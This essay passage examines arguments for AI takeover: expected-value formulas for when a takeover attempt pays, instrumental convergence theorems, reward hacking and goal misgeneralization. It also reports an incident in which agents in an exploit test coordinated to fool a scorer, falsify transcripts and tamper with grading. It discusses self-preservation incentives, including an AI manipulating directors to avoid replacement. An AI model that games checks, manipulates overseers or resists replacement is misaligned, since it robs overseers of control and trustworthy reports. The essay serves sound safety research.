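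In Carlsmith's view, the classic argument avoids these complications by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Then *p* is close to 1, so the AI risks little by trying. It can also choose a route that doesn't conflict with its aversions, so *c* is close to 0. Almost any goal that a takeover would serve even slightly better than lawful behaviour then becomes dangerous. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made a paperclip, and a failed takeover would leave it with none, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure of success. Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how small Bostrom imagines the downsides of a takeover would be for the AI.

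Even a takeover that carries no penalty and is certain to succeed can be worse than the alternative if the agent wants other things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world to be surer of the paperclip would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction, so this person stays home. In the formula, *b* is above 1 for this person.

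People who worry about AI disagree on whether developers can keep *c* high. A superintelligence might find a way around any prohibition, for instance by deceiving people in ways that its internal definition of lying doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. The problem is worst when the AI has many routes to power. If it could take power only by hacking data centres, developers would need to instil far fewer aversions, and fairly crude training might be enough.

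Carlsmith also distinguishes an aversion that an agent endorses, such as a principled commitment to honesty, from one it would discard if it could, such as a phobia it considers irrational. An AI that could change its own motivations might remove the second kind, which would lower *c*. Developers also cannot just make an AI averse to gaining any power. The logistics AI has to win contracts, buy trucks and outbid rivals, so its training must discourage unintended ways of gaining power without discouraging the intended ones.

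The formula also shows how partial measures can work together. Better security lowers *p*, and training can raise *c*. Giving an AI more of what it wants through lawful means raises *b*, and Carlsmith thinks there may be moral reasons to do this too. Societies deal with human crime similarly, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither measure has to be perfect.

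The comparison so far is between attempting a takeover now and never attempting one, but a patient agent can also wait. Suppose the version with the unlimited goal and no aversion has a 10% chance of success today and expects a 50% chance in three years. An attempt today is worth 0.1, which is better than the 0.05 from never attempting one. But waiting is worth 0.5 if the AI is sure it will still be there with the same goal, so it would run the company lawfully in the meantime. The owners could learn very little from its good behaviour. If it thought there was a 90% chance that they would replace it first, waiting would be worth only about 0.05, and it would do better to attempt a takeover at once.

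All of this assumes the AI weighs its options roughly by expected value and judges its chances fairly accurately. An AI that badly overrated its chances might attempt a takeover even when not trying had the higher expected value, and do great damage before it failed.

### Why companies might build such agents

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and goals, or something close to them, because useful work often requires it. To carry out a scientific experiment, finish a week-long coding project or run a company, a system has to plan, keep to its plans and aim for a particular result. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions, and that some could arise unintentionally, for instance in a model trained only to predict text. He is much less sure that the condition on payoff will be met, even for superintelligent agents.

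The best-known evidence on how much work AI agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert would need. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

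Carlsmith's time horizon is how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes, while METR's is how difficult a task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a programming task that would take a person a month and care only about passing the final test.

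METR's results are better evidence about planning and steady execution, because its long tasks don't split into independent pieces. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

Progress on this measure has been very fast. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March this already seemed much too conservative.

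METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

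The logistics AI's task lasts five years, or 10,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If the trend continued, reaching that length from a 40-hour week would take about eight doublings, or a little under two and a half years. This estimate is a rough guide at best.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people are probably the least serious of the problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

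A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs in research inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would add about five doublings, or 18 months, to the projection. Naam argues the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

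Running a company also takes judgement, and AI agents are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to appear. A company may need years to find out whether building a new port terminal was a good decision.

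### Whether companies could build something else

Demand for long autonomous work doesn't automatically produce agents that would seize power. Grace doubts that useful agents need anywhere near the coherence that would lead them to try. A utility maximiser always does whatever best promotes a fixed ranking of outcomes. Grace imagines a spectrum of systems that approach this ideal. An ordinary thermostat is near one end. A thermostat that also controls the windows is closer to the ideal, and one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is much closer. No real system can reach the ideal, because the calculations are too hard.

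Grace thinks that systems more like a thermostat than a maximiser could do a lot of useful work. A robot might tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of rules like "if X, then Y", without looking for strange new ways to do it. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If agents close to being maximisers tend to cause unpleasant surprises, customers have a reason to buy something else.

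Pressure to become coherent may not make an agent coherent. Omohundro argues that agents will fix inconsistent preferences because inconsistency wastes resources, but Grace gives an example in which the fix fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but values bananas, oranges and pears equally. Grace suspects that most attempts at repair would go better than this.

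The strongest reply comes from Grace's own concessions. Grace thinks that people, though far from perfect maximisers, are already close enough to be alarming, and some people have seized countries. A takeover requires only enough coherence to carry out one plan. Grace also expects buyers to choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Fixed rules will work badly for a logistics company whose rivals keep changing their methods, so its owners may well pay for an agent that can find new ways to profit.

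In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at tasks with short-term goals, but doubt that it will have as large an advantage in long-term planning. Small events can change the distant future unpredictably, so extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A human chief executive with excellent short-term AI tools might therefore do about as well as an AI chief executive. The owners of the logistics company could let AI tools set prices and routes while people decide the five-year strategy.

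Grace also argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators available by then. Agents do have an advantage in quick, frequent decisions, just as someone good at mental arithmetic does calculations more often than someone who has to get out a calculator. But for a single large financial decision, it is worth the trouble to use a calculator.

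But an agent that can revise its plan every hour doesn't have to foresee the next five years to run a company well through them. It can also consider the final goal in every part of the work, while a tool that handles one part may have no information about that goal. Competition then makes it harder for humans to keep control. If a rival's AI signs thousands of contracts a day, an executive will slow the company down by checking every contract, but will give up much of their control if they stop. METR's results on judgement support Barak and Edelman for now, but an owner might still choose an AI executive that is slightly worse at strategy than a human but far cheaper.

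In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggests a different division of work, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, superhuman ability comes from many separate services that each perform a bounded task. Developing new services is one of these tasks, so AI could speed up AI research without any single agent directing it toward a goal of its own. The logistics company might buy one service to forecast demand, another to plan routes and another to draft contracts. None of them would need to have the company's profit in five years as a goal.

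Someone still has to connect the services. A human manager could do it, but it would be faster to use another AI that decides which service to call next, checks the result and tries again. Carlsmith points out that if modular parts add up to an agent, his conditions apply to the agent as a whole. He agrees that such a design might still be safer. For instance, the owners could inspect what passes between the forecasting service and the contract service, which is harder when one network does everything.

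Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose removing agency from the most capable system altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system could help people with scientific research. It could also monitor other AI systems, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

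Carlsmith's analysis gives some independent support to the idea of a guard. Looking for backdoors in code, or judging whether a proposed action is dangerous, doesn't seem to require an AI that cares about the distant future.

But a non-agentic system can become part of an agent. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which orders would raise the logistics company's profit most, have a program carry them out, report the result and ask again. The owners would be tempted to do this because otherwise they would have to pay people to plan. Even if one company keeps its system non-agentic, another could still build an agent.

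The proposal is more promising as a guard than as a replacement for agents, because a guard only has to make a takeover attempt too unlikely to succeed to be worth the risk. The logistics AI with the five-year goal needs a chance of success above 80%. If it would be certain to succeed without a guard, a guard that stopped one attempt in four would deter it by lowering its chance to 75%. To deter the version with the unlimited goal and no aversion, the guard would have to stop at least 95 attempts in 100.

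## Whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power

The payoff calculation assumes a goal for the AI, and its result depends heavily on which goal that is. Nobody can check the goals of a system that doesn't exist yet. The argument from instrumental convergence seems to avoid this problem, because if power helps with almost any goal, almost any capable AI will seek it, whatever its developers intended. How much this argument proves depends on how far the AI would go to gain power.

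### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

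Bostrom includes the first claim in his definition of instrumental convergence and treats the second as following from it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Carlsmith's employee might decide not to steal the $10 million for the same reason.

The step to the third claim is larger still. Most people pursue money, far fewer commit serious crimes for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, and partly because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

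The argument for a takeover depends on the third claim. If the logistics AI outbids a rival for a warehouse, it is pursuing power in the sense of the second claim, as any growing company does.

The comparison with people doesn't show that AI systems would stop seeking power where people do. People who don't want to rule the world have human goals, such as friendship, leisure and a clear conscience, and an AI might have none of these. But someone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the AI's other goals wouldn't hold it back, and the fact that power is useful doesn't explain that.

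### A theorem about optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proof of a form of instrumental convergence. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, and treats the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a fixed reward, and the reward function, which lists these rewards, represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

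Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they take the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent in that state could do:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is in, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward it could collect from that moment on, including *R*(*s*). The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

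Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in a single state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 0.5. An agent that can stay in either of two linked states will choose the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the agent's power is 2/3. With nine linked states, the power is 0.9.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged, and nobody knows which ones future AI systems will have. Turner and colleagues therefore start with a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They count an action as optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, at least as many shuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

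In a simplified case, an agent can either stay on or shut down. It can reach nine states by staying on and one by shutting down. The agent is patient enough to care only about its average reward in the long run, so it goes to the best state and remains there. If its goal gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, it will shut down. But this goal has ten versions, each with the 1 in a different state, and the agent will stay on under nine of them. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best one, the agent will stay on under nine goals in ten.

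The proof shows that any goal that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the states behind the other door. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the rewards vary, most reward functions favour keeping Pac-Man alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

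This is a real result about shutdown, but it falls well short of showing that an AI would take over. It applies to optimal policies in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, which are rarely optimal, but they didn't prove it. They also conjecture, but didn't prove, that very patient agents gather resources at everyone else's expense.

In the theorem, shutdown is just one of many states an agent could end up in. The theorem equally implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, because there are many other places it could end up.

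### The Dreamland reply

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single off state behind the second door with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has 20 states and "stay on" still leads to nine, the best state could be any of 29. By the same count as before, 20 goals in 29, or about 69%, favour entering Dreamland. Dreamland also gives the agent more power by Turner and colleagues' formula, about 0.95 against 0.9 for staying on.

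Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, and both weaken their case. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily remove the danger by offering their AI systems a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in 20 different ways is hardly better than being off, they give up the method of counting states, which was their basis for predicting that agents would avoid shutdown.

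The second answer is better, and it doesn't remove the worry about shutdown. An AI that wants parcels to arrive would rate all 20 Dreamland states the same as being off, because no parcels move in any of them. So it would stay on, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. But this reasoning assumes that the AI's goal concerns the world outside the computer, and the theorem had seemed valuable because it needed no such assumption.

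Thorstad also objects that resistance to shutdown explains why people can't easily stop an AI that is already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try in the first place. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

His deepest objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its goal. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The shuffled version values robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote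 that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. How much more likely depends on how people train AI systems, which their model leaves out.

### What a random agent would choose

Tarsney agrees with part of this criticism but thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence, and he tries to state it without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of several outcomes. It assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and maximises expected value. A "random agent" is one whose values come from a process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of values, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then asks which positions a random agent would choose.

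In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers everything the other does and more. Suppose position 1 leads to outcome A for certain, while position 2 lets the agent choose between A and B. Ignoring ties, half of all random agents prefer B, so they choose position 2. The other half can get A either way, so they pick a position at random. In total, 75% choose position 2, so this kind of power makes an agent more likely to choose a position, but not certain to.

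The prediction becomes nearly certain if the stronger position improves the agent's options in every direction. Suppose outcomes A, B and C each have a one in three chance in a weak position, whatever the agent does. In a strong position, the agent can raise any one of them to one in two, which leaves the others at one in four each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three will prefer the strong position. For example, an agent that values them at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the weak position and 0.625 from the strong one. It would accept a risk of up to 20% of getting the worst outcome to reach the strong position, because 80% of 0.625 is 0.5.

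All-purpose resources such as money and energy may give an agent only roughly this kind of power, because real choices almost always close off some options while opening others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions that offer different outcomes. One position can count as more powerful than another if its range of options would include the other's after the outcomes swap labels. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, and more likely if the relabelled options fit inside the larger range with room to spare in every direction.

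Many pairs of positions still have no ranking by power. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to one in two, leaving the rest at one in six each.

| Agent | Average value from ruling out one outcome | Average value from raising one outcome |
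|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether the process that creates agents mostly produces ones that are easy to please. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem. Without some knowledge of an agent's goals, there will always be choices that we can't use instrumental convergence to predict.

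The problem does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would get an average value of 1 from it, and no position can be better for any agent. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the prediction to be most useful for an AI with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, unless the AI already expects to do very well without seeking power or trying would have very large downsides. If even the strongest can't hope for such control, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things, we may learn little from instrumental convergence.

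The argument from convergence therefore depends on the Seizure premise. If one AI could soon overpower everyone else, there is good reason to expect that many different goals would make seizing power attractive to it. But a reader who expects many AI systems, companies and governments to keep each other in check can accept all of Tarsney's theorems without drawing that conclusion.

Tarsney also treats power as a form of power-to. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get the toppings they wanted just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open how often such conflict would give an agent a reason to disempower others.

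### Gallow's doubts and a recent defence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He also considers agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality gives them only biases toward some choices. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that these include a bias toward keeping their desires unchanged and another toward choices that leave more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, and thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will act to promote its own survival.

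Tarsney's argument for survival depends on the idealised assumption that an agent that stays on could always do nothing and still get whatever its destruction would have brought about. If so, survival only adds options, but the argument has a gap where the assumption fails.

A preference for keeping options open might even favour leaving people in charge of their own lives. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Such a preference therefore need not lead an AI to seek conquest, but it would give people little protection from an AI that had no interest in dealing with them.

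Clark defends instrumental convergence without any assumption about random goals. He starts from the fact that people can override an AI by changing its goal or switching it off. For any goal that takes time, the possibility of an override lowers how much the AI can expect to achieve. If there is a 10% chance each year that the owners of the logistics company replace their AI, it has only a 59% chance of lasting five years. If it could halve the yearly risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 77%. The AI therefore has a reason to reduce the risk of an override, whether its goal is to make a profit, deliver parcels or make paperclips.

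Clark argues that even an AI with good intentions may have a reason to seek power. An AI that wants everyone to flourish has a reason not to kill people, but may still have a reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. Suppose ten directors can replace an AI that serves ten million people. Even if manipulation took away everything good in the directors' lives, the loss would be one-millionth of the total welfare the AI cares about. If the directors' compliance would improve the AI's prospects of achieving its goal by more than that, manipulating them would be worthwhile by this simple calculation.

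The argument requires the AI to treat its goal, and its own competence in pursuing it, as settled, so that it sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. An AI that was unsure what people wanted could have reason to let them stop it, because their decision to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. Clark also assumes that the agent has a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes, and some researchers propose building AI systems without one to make them easier to shut down.

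Even where these conditions hold, the result falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The logistics AI could lower its risk of being replaced by flattering the directors or becoming too useful to remove, but also by doing excellent, honest work. Clark accepts that his argument identifies "an incentive, not a prediction", because it gives the direction of the incentive but not its size.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

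Developers train an AI system for a purpose rather than choosing its goals at random, but the resulting system can miss that purpose in at least two ways.

Reward misspecification happens when the reward differs from what the developers want. In an example Thorstad describes, developers rewarded an agent for leaving as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible. It learned to stop watering and put a bucket over its head, so it saw no dry plants. Another system was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking.

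In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. The difference appears only when the situation changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Thorstad describes another agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

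Either failure could affect the logistics AI. If its reward depended on reported profit, it might learn to make the accounts look good. If profit rose with the number of trucks throughout its training, it might learn to aim for more trucks, and keep buying them even when they lost money.

Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen and that some will escape detection. But he points out that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To seize control, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. None of the known examples comes close to this, and many involve very simple systems.

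### Understanding and caring

The examples also involve systems that could not infer what their developers wanted, whereas language models usually can. This is Thorstad's main reason for optimism. In an example from Stuart Russell, a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and then asked whether it would consider giving people tumours. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

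The usual reply, which applies the orthogonality thesis to moral knowledge, is that understanding a value is different from caring about it. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well. GPT-4o's right answers show that it can work out which answers people would approve of, but a system that cared only about approval would give the same answers.

This reply shows that understanding what people want doesn't by itself make an AI safe, but Thorstad's observation still matters. Russell's story is frightening partly because the AI receives a short instruction and has no sense of what its users would mind. Developers no longer have to define human welfare by hand in a reward function, because a language model already has some concept of it before reinforcement learning begins. Training only has to make the model act on that concept.

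However, the model also has a concept of its grader, meaning the person or program that scores its work, so it can learn to aim for a high score instead. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Apollo Research's Alexander Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that does nothing except pass the tests. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it does the task properly. It has behaved as its developers intended, but its reason for doing so would no longer hold if it thought no grader would notice.

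Meinke calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A system can do either without the other. For example, the agent with the bucket on its head hacked its reward without having any concept of reward.

### Which motives spread during training

Researchers have begun to develop theories that predict which motives training will produce, instead of assuming that every goal is equally likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motive as a pattern in the system that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. A motive grows stronger to the extent that it produces behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. In reinforcement learning, this is mostly behaviour that earns high reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that when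 a behaviour is highly rewarded, the model becomes more skilled at it and the motive behind it is reinforced, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on in the same situation.

By this account, a good way to predict a system's goals is to ask which motives would have earned the most reward in training. The desire to rob an old lady may be one shuffle away from the desire to help her, but a model that robbed her in training would have scored badly.

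Thorstad expects goals to misgeneralize less as systems train in a wider range of situations. This is plausible for the coin game, because running to the right no longer reliably earns reward once developers put the coin in different places. But variety only removes goals that fail somewhere in training. It leaves the intended goal in place, along with the goal of getting whatever the grader rewards, which earns reward in every training situation.

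Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes this process mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

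Suppose, for example, that training consists of 1,000 rounds in a single environment. Every round could reinforce a habit that works only there. If developers instead spread the rounds evenly over 100 environments, only ten rounds could reinforce a habit that works in only one of them, while all 1,000 could still reinforce a motive that works everywhere.

*Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model to reach the same hypothesis, that with enough variety, reasoning about reward can dominate by the end of training even if it is rare at first. In this model, each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of such reasoning requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor to compensate. The evidence from real systems is more mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) found no growth in reward-seeking in the open model Olmo 3.

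However, trying to do what the user wants also earns high reward in every environment where the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grading is flawed. Such flaws matter because, as *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports, language models often learn to exploit them without being told to.

Where the grading doesn't separate the two motives, which one wins may depend on the system's dispositions before reinforcement learning starts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how an early lead can grow. The more often a model already acts on a motive, the more chances that motive has to earn reward. This gives developers an opportunity to establish good motives before that training starts.

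There is also direct evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the areas a model was trained in. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used realistic scenarios to train models in beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. This would be very surprising if training picked goals at random. But the tests measured behaviour, and Meinke's careful programmer would also do well on tests it thought someone was grading.

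### How far such goals would reach

The Goals premise requires goals that are broad in scope as well as misaligned, but the motives that training seems most likely to favour by mistake are often narrow. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, calls AI systems "fitness-seekers" if they aim at reward or at something similar that training selects for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls these goals plausible because they are simple and require no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. By contrast, an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips could also score well in training, but only by working out at each step that a high score now would help it make paperclips later.

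A typical reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so two copies of it have no goal in common and less reason to work together. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that people could satisfy many fitness-seekers at modest or trivial cost. This would make the best lawful option worth nearly as much to them as a takeover.

Redwood Research still expects fitness-seekers to carry some of the same catastrophic risks early on as AI systems that scheme toward a long-term goal, though fitness-seekers are easier to defend against. It also warns that wildly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of loss of control. One reason is that a reward that is easy to provide gives no protection against an AI that can take control with even less effort. Another is that the scope of a reward-seeker's goals depends on the reward. If developers train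 AI systems on projects that last for years, a system that cares about its reward has to care about what happens years ahead.

Training could give the logistics AI any of several goals. It might want real profit over the five years, as the owners intend, or only a high reported profit, which false accounts would satisfy. It might also want the company to grow, because growth and profit went together in training. Only the growth goal would fully meet the Goals premise, since it has no deadline or upper limit. The owners would see the same behaviour whichever goal the AI had, as long as honest expansion was the best way to raise reported profit.

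## What AI agents have done so far

Some AI agents have already faced situations in which honest work was no longer the best way to score well. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test in which many of the tasks were impossible, and hundreds of the agents spent days looking for another way to pass.

Cases like this are easy to misread because almost anything an agent does to get round an obstacle gives it control of something. Seeking control in order to finish a task is different from seeking control over people. If the logistics AI breaks into a port's computers to release a delayed shipment, it commits a crime to get a job done. Blackmailing the director who plans to replace it would be an attempt to control a person, which is closer to a takeover. The break-in can lead to control over people, since whoever runs the port's computers can dictate terms to everyone who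 uses the port, but a claim that an agent would go that far needs separate evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and from a copy of the messages the agents sent each other. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

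The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. But the test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, contrary to their intent, the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access to reach the flag.

OpenAI started the runs on 7 July and meant each agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents would see a note, and left one asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,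 which is available to the public.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted it and received full marks. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. ("Believed" here describes what the agents wrote and how they acted.) They spent the next few days trying to fool that scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

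The agents organised this work themselves. About ten hours after the first note, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents tried to replace impossible tasks with solvable ones, and others tried to falsify their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. The agents adopted rules for sharing equipment that let one agent put another's plan on hold or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

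Some experiments put an agent's own chance of passing at risk, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, or that expected the scorer to fail them because they had already seen the calculated flag. One recruit had promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, then asked for two more hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and it appears to have agreed. But the agent that first thought of setting traps to learn about the scorer removed its own trap minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated the risk of spoiling its run at more than 10% and saw little to gain.

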